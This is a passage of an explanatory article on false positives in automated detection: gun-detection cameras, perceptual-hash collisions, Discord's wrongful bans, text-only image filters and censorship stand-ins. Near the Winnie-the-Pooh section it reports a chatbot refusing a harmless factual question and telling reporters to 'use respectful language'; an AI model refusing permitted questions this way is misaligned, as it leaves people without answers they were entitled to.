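| False-positive rate of 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
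| 100 guns instead of 10 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

Even if the system detected every gun, the share of false alerts would hardly change. If the false-positive rate were a hundred times lower, about half of the alerts would still be false. The share in the original example is similar to Baltimore County's, but the example uses invented numbers, so the similarity is no evidence about Omnilert's accuracy.

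An alert can have a high confidence rating and still probably be wrong. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a rating of 90%. Suppose a company tests a detector on pictures of which half show guns, and nine out of ten objects that it rates at 90% are guns. In a school where one object in 100,000 is a gun, harmless objects are about 100,000 times as common as guns. The odds that an object rated at 90% is a gun then fall from nine to one to about nine to 100,000, or a probability of 0.009%. A company can adjust its ratings for how rare guns are, but a 90% rating is only a 90% probability if the adjustment is right.

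It can still make sense to send alerts that are mostly false. If an alert has a probability *p* of being right, sending it is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of missing a gun is greater than 1 − *p* times the harm of a false alert. The lowest probability that justifies an alert is therefore

$$p^*=\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where the *C*s stand for the two harms. If missing a gun is 999 times as harmful as making a member of staff look at a harmless picture, *p*\* is 0.1%, and an alert with a 0.9% chance of being right is well worth sending.

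A false alert does far more harm if it brings officers with drawn guns. If missing a gun is only 19 times as harmful as that, *p*\* rises to 5%, and the same alert doesn't justify sending them. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the cut-off clearly must depend on what happens after an alert. In its statement on the lawsuit, Omnilert says that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This is a good argument for a low cut-off when the next step is a second look at the picture, but not for sending armed officers based on the alert alone.

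### The case for the cameras, and the gun at Antioch

The main argument for these systems is that they may spot a gun before anyone fires it. They also need less equipment and fewer staff than the alternatives. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed the state's 24 school systems, four of which used AI to analyse camera video. Setup cost an average of about $3,000 per school, plus $100 to $300 a year for each camera. Walk-through detectors with AI cost about $100,000 each and need at least two staff to run a lane, but unlike cameras, they can find hidden metal weapons.

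Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones asked for a review after Kenwood. He said the school district and police had shown him cases where Omnilert's system helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district's update doesn't describe those cases. Security professionals interviewed by SecurityInfoWatch did not think incidents like Kenwood were a reason to keep AI out of schools.

Little independent evidence shows that the cameras prevent violence. Seven Maryland school systems told the Center for School Safety that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some mentioned a strong deterrent effect. Those answers cover metal detectors as well as cameras, and the Center knows of no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that total doesn't show how many were real or how many guns the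 software missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. Omnilert's system was active at the school but did not detect the pistol. Mitchell told Undark that the student had not brandished it within view of the cameras running the software. If that is right, the software never received a picture of the gun, so it did not mistake the gun for something harmless. In that case, a lower cut-off would have produced more false alerts elsewhere in the school without finding this weapon.

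A detection rate measured on pictures of guns therefore overstates how many guns a system will find in a building. If only half of the guns in a building come into view and the software recognises 95% of those, it finds 47.5% of the total (these numbers are also invented). A gun may also come into view too late for a warning to help. At Antioch, the student fired ten shots in 17 seconds.

Omnilert has since recommended that schools run the software on every eligible camera where they can. That should bring more guns into view, but the software would also check more harmless objects and gestures, so false alerts would probably increase.

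## Why do image moderation systems flag harmless pictures?

Some image moderation systems, like weapon-detection cameras, have to interpret new scenes. They use a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to estimate how likely a picture is to belong to a forbidden category, such as nudity. Other systems use a matcher, which checks whether a picture is a copy of one that moderators have already banned.

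A classifier flags a harmless picture when something in it looks like the members of a forbidden category, while a matcher does so when the picture resembles one particular banned picture in the few respects that the software records. A person comparing those two pictures might see no resemblance.

### Onions, rockets and a statue

In October 2020, Facebook removed an advertisement for Walla Walla onions. The AI Incident Database's *Facebook’s Algorithm Mistook an Advertisement of Onions as Sexual Suggestive Content* identifies the advertiser as The Seed Company by E.W. Gaze, a Canadian business. According to Techdirt's *Facebook's AI Continues To Struggle With Identifying Nudity*, the picture showed a handful of onions in a wicker basket. In its notice, Facebook objected to "products with overtly sexual positioning", and in a later message it called the picture "sexually suggestive".

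Facebook admitted the mistake. Meg Sinclair, its head of communications in Canada, said the company uses automated technology to keep nudity off its apps, but that this technology sometimes "doesn't know a walla walla onion from a, well, you know". The company restored the advertisement and apologised.

Sinclair's statement doesn't explain which part of the picture misled the software. Techdirt suggests the onions' round shape and flesh tones, which is plausible but is a guess from looking at the picture. The notices don't help much, because their wording probably comes from a standard list of reasons for removal.

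The AI Incident Database entry *Twitter's AI Moderation Tool Misidentified Rockets as Pornography* reports that in January 2023, Twitter's automated moderation mistook pictures of rocket launches for pornography and wrongly suspended accounts. The entry relies on one Business Insider article, which repeats what a former Twitter employee told Quartz. The employee blamed the company's reliance on machine learning. The entry gives no evidence that the rockets' shape caused the mistake.

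It isn't certain that a classifier was responsible. The article says that Twitter mistook the rockets for "intimate" content, but matchers are also used to find intimate pictures. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes StopNCII, a database that lets platforms recognise intimate pictures reported by the people in them. The employee's mention of machine learning suggests a classifier, but some matchers also use machine learning.

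In August 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocked posts showing *La David*, a nude by the Italian sculptor Jago, and restricted his account. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation System Censors Artistic Nude Content by Sculptor Jago* lists six Italian news reports on the case. The AI-generated notes beside these reports agree that an algorithm flagged the posts, but one describes a system "without human oversight", while another says that a human has the final decision.

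Unlike a basket of onions, *La David* depicts a naked body. The posts may have been removed because the software recognised the body but not that it was a sculpture, much as CLIP failed to distinguish some real animals from statues and toys. Or they may have been removed because the software recognised the sculpture but applied a rule that made no exception for art, in which case the fault lay in Meta's rule.

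Journalists reported these cases because they were funny or embarrassing, so they can't show how often classifiers make such mistakes.

### Turning a picture into a row of bits

The simplest way to find copies of a picture is with a cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. Two different pictures will almost never have the same code, but a platform that relied on these codes would miss a banned picture that had been saved at a smaller size. Matching systems therefore often use a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, although this tolerance also makes false matches possible.

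Ofcom explains a simple kind called average hashing, which works as follows:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 8 × 8 pixels.
3. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 pixels.
4. Write 1 for each pixel that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a row of 64 bits.
5. Compare this row with a banned picture's row by counting the positions where they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

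If *h*(*x*) is the hash of the new picture *x*, *D* is the database of banned hashes and *d* is the Hamming distance, the software reports a match when

$$\min_{g\in D} d\big(h(x),g\big)\le\tau$$

where the cut-off τ is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

The hash keeps only a rough layout of light and dark. The first step removes colour, the second removes detail, and the fourth removes information about how much brighter one area is than another. A perceptual hash measures how similar whole pictures look and contains no information about what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

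Platforms generally use more elaborate hashes. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA to find known child sexual abuse material. Microsoft has not published its full workings, but Steinebach (2024) reconstructs the likely steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The software shrinks the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks, and measures how sharply the brightness changes in four directions within each block. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, breaks the picture into waves of light and dark and produces 256 bits. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network.

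### Why do grids and blank pictures collide?

When two different pictures get the same hash, researchers call it a collision. A version of average hashing that shrinks pictures to 4 × 4 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a bold checked pattern shrinks to the brightness values on the left, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

$$\begin{matrix}220&40&220&40\\40&220&40&220\\220&40&220&40\\40&220&40&220\end{matrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{matrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{matrix}$$

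The average is 130, so each 220 becomes a 1 and each 40 becomes a 0. Now suppose a photograph of a pale tiled floor has values of 190 and 170 in the same arrangement. Its average is 180, so each 190 becomes a 1 and each 170 becomes a 0. The two hashes are identical, although one picture is starkly black and white and the other is almost uniformly pale.

The table adds four more pictures, also with invented values.

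| Picture | Average brightness | Hash | Bits that differ from the checked pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold checked pattern | 130 | 1010 0101 1010 0101 | 0 |
| Pale tiled floor | 180 | 1010 0101 1010 0101 | 0 |
| Blank white page | 250 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 | 8 |
| Black screen | 5 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 | 8 |
| Chessboard with 8 × 8 squares | 130 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 | 8 |
| Dark sofa against a light wall | 128 | 1111 1111 0000 0000 | 8 |

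On a blank page or a black screen, no pixel is brighter than the average, so every bit is 0. The chessboard gets the same hash because each of the 16 pixels left after shrinking covers two light squares and two dark ones, which blend into the same grey. The sofa has a different hash from the others in the table, but it would share that hash with any picture that is light at the top and dark at the bottom. In *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, Farid expects a hash that divides the picture into 36 blocks and records their average colours to have a similar problem with landscapes that have blue sky above green hills.

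A 16-bit hash has only 65,536 possible values, so collisions are unavoidable. PDQ uses 256 bits, but the bits of real pictures are not independent, which makes collisions more likely than they would be with independent bits. In a checked pattern, for example, a few bits are enough to predict all the others. If each bit were an independent coin flip, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, and they would differ in fewer than 80 less than once in a billion comparisons. The documentation for a PDQ program on pkg.go.dev gives Meta's recommended cut-off as 31, so unrelated pictures would practically never match.

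Steinebach found signs of the same problem in PhotoDNA. When he hashed nine simple test patterns, two pairs of different patterns had identical hashes. In one pair, one pattern was a lighter version of the other. He suggests that the software either adjusts contrast or had already reached its maximum value of 255 for both. In the hash of one of these patterns, 132 of the 144 numbers were 0, which left little to distinguish it from others. Patterns with more lines produced more varied hashes. The hashes of ordinary photographs are also unevenly distributed. Across 160,000 photographs, the numbers averaged about 64, whereas an even spread from 0 to 255 would average 127.5.

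Collisions also occur between pictures that are neither blank nor regular. Ofcom reproduces two unaltered pictures from the labelled photograph collection ImageNet that look different but have the same NeuralHash code.

As a partial safeguard, PDQ calculates a quality score from 0 to 100 along with each hash, based on how much the brightness varies across the picture. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score below 50, which should remove most blank pictures. This probably wouldn't exclude a chessboard, because it is full of sharp changes in brightness.

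A single bad entry in the database can cause many false matches. If it contains the hash of a blank or checkered picture, every harmless picture with a similar hash will match it. Such entries can come from banned videos, because software may hash their frames one at a time, including fades to black and opening credits. Farid advises removing these parts before hashing the video. Bad entries may be hard to find later, because a hash doesn't show the original picture and it can be illegal to keep the original for comparison.

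### How close is close enough?

The number of false matches also depends on the cut-off. Farid illustrates this with ten versions of a photograph of a welder, ranging from the original to heavily distorted copies, and two unrelated pictures. With a hash based on changes in brightness, the worst copy is at a distance of 0.52 from the original, and the unrelated pictures are at 0.60 and 0.63. A cut-off of 0.55 would separate the copies from the unrelated pictures. A cut-off of 0.50 would miss the worst copy (a false negative), and one of 0.61 would match an unrelated picture (a false positive).

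Among millions of pictures, there is unlikely to be a clear gap between altered copies of a banned picture and harmless pictures that resemble it. A platform that wants to catch more copies has to accept weaker resemblances as matches, which can also flag more harmless pictures. Classifiers involve the same choice, but raising the score a classifier requires reduces the number of flags, while raising the distance a matcher allows increases it.

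Steinebach measured how many copies PhotoDNA misses when the cut-off is small. He re-saved 2,000 photographs with ordinary JPEG compression and checked how many the software still recognised. It recognised 5% of them with a cut-off of 25, 48% at 50, 76% at 75 and 91% at 100. He knew of no official cut-off and left the choice to the software's users.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) measures the effect on both kinds of error. It tests software that traces pictures to a register of originals, which involves the same kind of search as moderation but for a different purpose. The test pictures included altered copies of registered ones. One method used PDQ, and another compared embeddings from DINOv2, the model trained on pictures without text. In all four cases below, the software ran the same extra check on local details before accepting a match.

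| Method | Cut-off | Altered copies found | Rate of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | closer match required | 48% | 0.5% |
| PDQ | weaker match accepted | 56% | 9.6% |
| DINOv2 | closer match required | 60% | 0.4% |
| DINOv2 | weaker match accepted | 79% | 16.4% |

Accepting weaker matches raised the share of copies PDQ found by 8 percentage points but multiplied its false matches by 19. DINOv2's share rose more, but so did its false matches. Making the check on local details much stricter eliminated false matches, but PDQ then found only about 7% of the copies and DINOv2 21%. Pictures that people share without altering them much should be easier to find than these copies.

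A cut-off that works for a small database may be too loose for a large one, because every additional entry is another chance of a false match. If *f* is the probability that a harmless picture matches any one entry and the database has *N* entries, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

assuming that the entries are independent. With a million entries and an *f* of one in 10 million, about 9.5% of harmless pictures would match something. Doubling the database would raise this to about 18%. In practice, entries resemble one another and some pictures are much more prone to collisions, so the false matches would be concentrated among fewer pictures.

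Farid considers even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 too high for a major platform with billions of uploads a day. At that rate, every billion harmless pictures would produce 100,000 false alarms. These could easily outnumber the correct detections, because banned pictures are a tiny share of uploads.

The rates that companies and charities quote are far lower. Apple put the chance of NeuralHash wrongly flagging a user's account at one in a trillion, but that is the rate per account, not per comparison of two pictures. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity, claimed in a study that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was below one in a trillion. Steinebach thinks that figure may be unrealistically low and based partly on mathematical assumptions instead of tests.

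There is a strong case for tolerating some false matches. In 2020, the same charity received over 21 million reports of apparent child sexual abuse material. More than 20 million came from Facebook's services, and Farid says perceptual hashing generated the vast majority of these. The method is also spreading to other kinds of material. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching to find intimate pictures shared without consent.

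### The Discord bans

In July 2026, the messaging service Discord admitted wrongly banning about 8,200 accounts since May, plus another 200 over a single weekend. Users reported losing their accounts after posting pictures of chessboards, spreadsheets and the video game Minecraft's inventory screen, which shows a player's items in a grid of squares.

Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes Discord as saying that its systems compare pictures with "known harmful material" and acknowledging that "similarity matching can produce false positives". When the software flags a picture, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee has reviewed it. A bug made the software ban the account instead and kept the ban in place even after staff had, in the words quoted by GMX, "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

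Discord has therefore confirmed two separate faults, the false matches and the bug that turned them into lasting bans. Many other claims about the case remain unconfirmed. According to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids*, a Reddit user suggested that the system uses perceptual hashing. That would fit Discord's description of similarity matching, but so would a system that compares embeddings. If the suggestion is right, a blank or checkered picture in the database could explain why so many grids matched, though nobody outside the company has been able to verify this.

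It is also unclear which banned material the pictures matched. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026), one user claims that Discord flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material. Gamereactor's *Discord unbans around 200 users affected by a bug* reports that "it's believed" this happened to all the grid pictures. Discord's statement refers more generally to harmful material.

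It is also unclear how many of the pictures were grids. PetaPixel and Dellinger attribute the more than 8,000 bans to pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. But the AI Incident Database's *Discord's Automated Moderation System Reportedly Wrongfully Banned More Than 8,000 Users* (2026) includes a headline from The Verge that mentions "grids and other 'benign' images". People banned over less distinctive pictures may have had no reason to suspect a pattern, so online complaints could exaggerate the share of grids.

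LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* reports that the bug bypassed human review, but Discord says an employee checked the pictures and cleared the accounts, and the software then failed to lift the bans. Something similar happened at Kenwood High School, where staff recognised that the gun alert was false and cancelled it within two minutes, but the police still came.

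Discord says it has restored every account. X users added a note to its post disputing this, and some people were still reporting that they couldn't log in.

Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bans affected roughly one in 24,000 of them. This share differs from the matcher's false-positive rate, because a user may post thousands of pictures and a single false match was apparently enough for a ban.

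As with gun alerts, the right cut-off for a match depends on the action that follows it. A weak match may justify pausing someone's uploads until an employee has checked the picture, but not a permanent ban. Discord's bug made each false match more harmful, although the software flagged pictures as before.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls human verification of matches important wherever the stakes are high. Ofcom's draft guidance on intimate images lets services decide how much to check, but asks them to consider how reliable their matches are, including whether they have set the software to catch as many copies as possible. It also asks them to regularly adjust the amount of review based on the errors they find. Looking at errors regularly could have revealed Discord's problem well before July, since its reviewers had been clearing the same kinds of harmless pictures since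 May.

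## Why can a filter that reads only words miss what a picture shows?

Unlike the systems that wrongly flagged onions and chessboards, a text filter doesn't examine pictures, and the same words can accompany a harmless picture or a forbidden one. Research since 2024 has found this weakness in the filters of text-to-image services, but people have used it in political speech for decades.

### The argument and its missing premise

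The argument that text filters must make mistakes usually runs like this:

1. Many different descriptions can lead to pictures that look the same.
2. Whether a picture is harmful depends on how it looks.
3. A text filter checks only the description.
4. So a text filter must either miss some harmful pictures or refuse some harmless requests.

Pictures that look alike can have very different descriptions, as with the two city streets in Gideoni and colleagues' study. People tend to describe what interests them in a picture and leave out much of how it looks. For example, the caption of a film still may name the actor and the scene but not mention the red stain on the actor's shirt.

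But this doesn't prove the conclusion on its own. If each description always led to one particular picture, a text filter with a complete list of the descriptions that lead to forbidden pictures would never make a mistake, even if a million descriptions led to the same picture. Nobody could write such a list, because people can describe a scene in endless ways, but a language model that was good enough at predicting pictures from words might overcome this practical difficulty.

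A filter that reads only words treats identical text the same way, so it will sometimes be wrong if the same words can lead to both harmful and harmless pictures. Prompts leave much of a picture open, as Wang and colleagues found with their generated images. The link between words and pictures is even looser on a social platform, where people can attach any caption to any picture.

We can calculate how often even the best text filter would be wrong. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of requests with the wording *w*, and *p*(*w*) the share of those requests that lead to a harmful picture. A filter that allows this wording is wrong in a share *p*(*w*) of cases, and one that refuses it is wrong in a share 1 − *p*(*w*). The best it can do is choose whichever is smaller, so its lowest possible error rate is

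$$E_{\min}=\sum_w P(w)\,\min\big(p(w),\,1-p(w)\big)$$

The lowest error rate a filter can reach by reading only words is zero only if every wording either always leads to a harmful picture or never does. A better language model can bring a filter closer to this limit but not below it.

A picture's harm doesn't always depend on how it looks. Judging by appearance suits rules against gore or nudity in generated pictures, but not a rule that covers only real injuries, and still less a rule against false captions or offers of sex. In those cases the words may be better evidence than the pixels. An image filter can miss what the words show, because it can't distinguish identical pictures posted for different purposes.

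A text filter checks only words, but the people who maintain it can look at pictures. When a forbidden picture becomes popular, they can add the words people use for it to the filter's list. The list then reflects some information about pictures, but only after the picture has spread, and the filter also blocks anyone who uses those words for something else.

### A thousand requests for a red liquid

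As an example with invented numbers, suppose a text-to-image service receives 1,000 requests that mention the same common red liquid. Ten are meant to produce gory pictures and 990 harmless ones, and all of them work as intended. The service could block the word, allow it, or allow it and check the finished pictures with an image filter that detects 90% of gory pictures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

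| Method | Gory pictures stopped | Gory pictures missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the word | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Allow the word | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Allow the word and check the picture | 9 | 1 | about 20 |

If every mistake counted the same, the best choice would be to allow everything. That would make only 10 mistakes in 1,000 requests (99% accuracy), while the image filter makes about 21.

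The comparison changes if missing a gory picture is worse than refusing a harmless request. The image filter stops nine gory pictures but wrongly refuses about 20 requests, so it is better than allowing everything if a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Blocking the word stops one more gory picture than the image filter but refuses about 970 more harmless requests, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 970 times as bad. A service might judge some kinds of picture to be that harmful, but probably not ordinary gore.

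A list of blocked words can be a sensible first check if it contains only words that people rarely use innocently. If 990 of the 1,000 requests had been attempts to get gore, blocking the word would have stopped all 990 and wrongly refused only 10. Such a list handles the red liquid poorly because nearly everyone who names it wants something harmless.

### What does the rest of the request add?

A filter that reads the whole request can use the words around the name of the liquid. Someone who mentions a dinner table probably wants something different from someone who mentions a wound. Suppose the same 1,000 requests fall into three groups. The numbers are again invented.

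| The rest of the request describes | Requests | Aim at gore | Aim at something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| an everyday scene | 900 | 1 | 899 |
| an injury | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| nothing that settles the matter | 90 | 3 | 87 |

If the filter refuses only the requests that describe an injury, it stops six of the ten gory pictures. It also wrongly refuses four requests, perhaps for posters about first aid, which is far fewer than the 990 that blocking the word would have refused. The filter makes eight mistakes, compared with ten if the service allows everything. Eight is the lowest number possible with these groups, because the formula adds one mistake for the everyday scenes, four for the injuries and three for the unclear requests.

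Dividing requests into finer groups can never raise the lowest possible error rate, so reading more of the request should help if the filter uses the information well, though it may not help much. To stop nine gory pictures in this example, the text filter would also have to refuse the unclear requests, and it would then wrongly refuse 91 harmless ones. The image filter stopped nine with about 20 wrong refusals.

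A filter that uses embeddings to compare meaning can recognise a paraphrase of a forbidden request even if it contains none of the words on a blocklist. But it catches only descriptions that are close in meaning to forbidden ones, and a picture can look like a forbidden one even if its description means something different.

### Rubber ducks in place of tanks

Censors and online platforms have faced the same choice with political and sexual stand-ins, which people show or name in place of something forbidden. In the political cases, "harmful" can only mean "unwelcome to the authorities". A list of words fails in the same ways whether it is used to suppress criticism of a government or to keep gore off a website, though these aims are very different.

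On 4 June 2013, the 24th anniversary of the crackdown on protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, an altered version of the famous "Tank Man" photograph spread on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The original shows a man standing in front of a line of tanks. According to The World (2013), an anonymous user had covered each of the four tanks with a picture of a giant rubber duck. The duck was a 54-foot artwork by the Dutch artist Florentijn Hofman, which was floating in Hong Kong's harbour at the time.

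The two pictures have the same arrangement, with one small figure facing a row of large things on a wide road, even though a rubber duck looks nothing like a tank. Other versions kept this arrangement but used different objects. SBS's *'Big Yellow Duck' search banned on Tiananmen anniversary* (2013) describes one made of Lego and another based on the video game Angry Birds. In a third, a cow stood in front of a line of bulldozers. Viewers have to know the original photograph to understand these pictures, but they don't need a caption that mentions tanks, the square or the date.

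Weibo responded by adding "big yellow duck" to its already long list of blocked search terms. *Tiananmen Square Anniversary* (pkumar, 2013) reports that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, published 71 of the blocked terms, many of them variations on the numbers six, four and 1989. Weibo also blocked "today" and "tonight" and, according to The Independent, "tomorrow" and "that day".

These blocks must have affected far more people than the censors intended. Hofman's duck was a popular attraction, and Naharnet's *Chinese Website Bans Searches for 'Yellow Duck'* (2013) reports that imitations stood in several mainland cities. Someone looking up the local duck got a notice citing "relevant laws and regulations". No source gives the number of blocked searches, but a search for "today" could be about almost anything, so very few people who made one can have been looking for Tank Man.

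Users could not always tell that a filter was responsible. For a few days before the anniversary, Weibo responded to some sensitive searches by showing harmless results or saying there were none. One set of harmless results was about a 1976 protest in the same square. By the evening of 3 June, the usual notices were back. A filter that gives no notice is harder to complain about, because someone who gets no results may assume nobody has written about the subject.

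Blocking "big yellow duck" did not stop other versions of the picture. When Internet Monitor's *Culture Memes as Creative Resistance on Tiananmen Square Anniversary* appeared, the version with the cow was getting past Weibo's censors, and the word "cow" was still allowed. Blocking that word would also have blocked searches about farming, food and milk. Because the resemblance came from the arrangement of the objects, anyone could swap in other objects, each with an everyday name.

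pkumar concluded that Weibo's text filters were growing more sophisticated while the site seemed "less able to police images". That is probably right as a comparison, but Weibo did remove pictures. International Business Times' *Chinese Netizens Commemorate Tiananmen 'May 35th' Massacre* reports that the China Media Project, a research programme associated with the University of Hong Kong, posted the duck picture on its own Weibo account and lost it in less than 60 seconds. The Lego and Angry Birds versions came down as well. Weibo may have used software that recognised copies of a banned picture, or its staff may have been watching that account closely.

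The picture also reappeared the year after it was removed, according to KQED's *How A Rubber Duck Meme Sidestepped Censorship on Tiananmen Square Anniversary*.

### The ice cream with a wafer cannon

Nine years later, a Chinese livestream may have got into trouble by accident over the same resemblance. On the evening of 3 June 2022, the eve of the anniversary, the popular salesman Li Jiaqi was presenting goods when a layered ice cream appeared on camera, with Oreos where a tank has wheels and a wafer that looked like a cannon. The broadcast then stopped abruptly.

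The China Project's *‘Lipstick King’ Li Jiaqi returns to ecommerce livestreaming after ‘tank dessert’ incident* (2022) reports that Li's team blamed "technical difficulties" and that many people suspected censorship. This is unconfirmed, but Li stayed off the air until September, longer than a technical fault would usually last. Many people also doubted that he had meant to refer to the crackdown.

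If censors stopped the broadcast, they were reacting to what the dessert looked like and the date it was shown. A text filter could have checked every word in the product description and found nothing to block. The same ice cream might have been allowed in October. If Li meant nothing by it, this was a false positive even by the censors' own standards, and he lost more than three months of work because of it.

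The sudden silence may also have drawn attention to what the censors wanted to hide. CBS News' *Did China silence a social media influencer over a tank-shaped ice cream?* reports that it mystified Li's millions of followers. Other users then looked for an explanation and pointed out the date.

### A bear that resembled a president

The comparison between China's leader Xi Jinping and Winnie-the-Pooh began when Weibo users paired a photograph of Xi walking beside the American president Barack Obama in June 2013 with a picture of Pooh walking beside Tigger. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2017), users matched a 2014 handshake between Xi and the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe with a picture of Pooh and the donkey Eeyore. In 2015 a photograph of Xi standing through the roof of a parade car appeared with a picture of a toy Pooh in a toy car. The consultancy Global Risk Insights called this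 pair "China's most censored photo" of the year.

The resemblance comes partly from build and partly from pose. Ju (2017), in *Winnie-the-Pooh banned in China for resembling the president*, notes that the figures in the first pair of pictures stood in almost identical positions. Putting the pictures side by side probably also makes the likeness seem stronger. A commentator for Michigan Public (2023) could see the likeness but thought it might be "just the power of suggestion".

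Bach (2018) dates the first removals of Winnie-the-Pooh from Chinese websites to 2013. The best-documented restrictions came in July 2017, shortly before a Communist Party congress, when Weibo began rejecting some comments containing Pooh's Chinese name. The messaging service WeChat also withdrew a set of animated Pooh pictures. The authorities gave no explanation, according to *Oh, bother* (2017).

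Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. The Bookseller cites a report that Weibo had censored posts containing the name over the weekend. But Michel Hockx, a professor of Chinese literature at the University of Notre Dame, told the magazine that people could still search for the name and use it in their own posts, but not in comments on other people's posts. "Weibo users are mystified and so am I", he said. Ju found that the error message for comments was gone by Tuesday of that week.

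One possible reason for treating comments differently is that they appear under other people's posts. The name "Winnie" is harmless under a bookshop's advertisement, but under a news photograph of Xi it compares him to the bear without a picture of the bear. If Weibo had this in mind, it was using a comment's position as a rough form of context. But its rule refused comments containing the name under both kinds of post, so anyone discussing the children's books in a comment would have received the same error message.

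TheJournal.ie (2017) reports that many photographs of Pooh were still circulating, and quotes an observer who found it "very murky what's allowed and what isn't". So Weibo was refusing harmless comments while people could still use pictures of the bear to make the comparison. In other cases, censors removed references to steamed buns, a staple breakfast food in China, because "Steamed Bun Xi" was one of the president's nicknames.

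An image filter that recognises Pooh wouldn't solve this problem. It is easy enough to write a rule for the paired photographs, because Xi and the bear appear together, but the bear alone looks the same in an advertisement and in a political joke. Bach reports that pictures of "king Winnie" appeared on Weibo in February 2018 in response to the prospect of Xi's indefinite rule. A censor would need the caption or the date, and preferably both, to recognise such a picture as criticism.

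When reporters for CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* later asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen a factual question about Pooh, it responded by telling them to "use respectful language" and suggesting other subjects. This was a false positive based entirely on words, since the question included no picture and made no joke. The report's claim that China "effectively banned" the character from the country is overstated, because Hockx found many posts about Pooh at the height of the 2017 restrictions, and books and toys remain on sale.

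### The flag and the watermelon

A watermelon's red flesh, black seeds, and green and white rind have the four colours of the Palestinian flag. The fruit and the flag otherwise look nothing alike, so the resemblance would disappear in a black-and-white photograph. An image-matching program that first converts pictures to greyscale, as average hashing does, would miss it too.

After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israel banned public displays of the Palestinian flag. OPB's *Why watermelons are a symbol of Palestinian solidarity* (2024) reports that people could be arrested for displaying the flag or even its colours. Israel lifted the ban in 1993 under the Oslo Accords, but in 2023 its national security minister ordered Palestinian flags removed from public spaces.

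The artist Sliman Mansour traces the watermelon's link with the Palestinian flag to Israeli censors. In 1980 the Israeli army closed an exhibition in Ramallah by Mansour and two other artists, Nabil Anani and Issam Badr. In Mansour's account to DW, an officer later told the artists to avoid political subjects and suggested that they paint flowers or a nude figure instead. When one of them asked about painting a flower in the colours of the flag, the officer replied that the ban would apply even to a watermelon.

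If Mansour remembers correctly, the censor judged pictures by how they looked, not by their titles or captions. This avoided the weakness of a text filter but created another, because red, green, black and white also occur together in fruit and flowers. The burden fell on artists, who needed the censorship office's approval to exhibit any painting. A rule about appearance can therefore be as crude as a rule about words if it picks out a feature that many harmless things share.

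Other parts of the watermelon's history are less certain. According to OPB, people disagree about how the symbol began. *The New York Times* wrote in 1993 that young men in Gaza had once faced arrest for carrying sliced watermelons, but The National reports that the newspaper later retracted the claim because it couldn't confirm it. The story of the officer depends largely on Mansour's memory.

The watermelon has since become an emoji, which the Christian Science Monitor's *Seeds of resistance* describes as the latest of many online signs of political dissent. Unlike a photograph of a watermelon, the emoji is a character with its own code, so a text filter can recognise it every time. But the code is the same in a message about Gaza and in a recipe for fruit salad. A platform that blocked the emoji would stop both, much as blocking the name of the red liquid would also stop harmless requests.

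### Aubergines, peaches and Meta's two-part test

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar problem with emoji that people use as sexual symbols. The usual examples are the aubergine and the peach, which people use this way because they roughly resemble parts of the body. In July 2019 the company updated its rules for Facebook and Instagram, and the new text mentioned "contextually specific and commonly sexual emojis or emoji strings", as quoted in Fox 35 Orlando's *Facebook and Instagram ban ‘sexual’ use of eggplant and peach emojis* (2019).

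The rule applied only to posts that contained a commonly sexual emoji and also, at least indirectly, offered or asked for nude pictures, sex, sexual partners or sexual conversation. Some headlines made it sound like a ban on the emoji themselves. Refinery29's *R.I.P., Peach* (2019) concluded that people could still put an aubergine emoji beside a photograph of home-made eggplant parmesan. Instagram said the same to the *New York Post*, according to WKMG's *Facebook, Instagram ban ‘sexual' use of eggplant, peach emojis* (2019): "We aren't taking action on simply the emojis".

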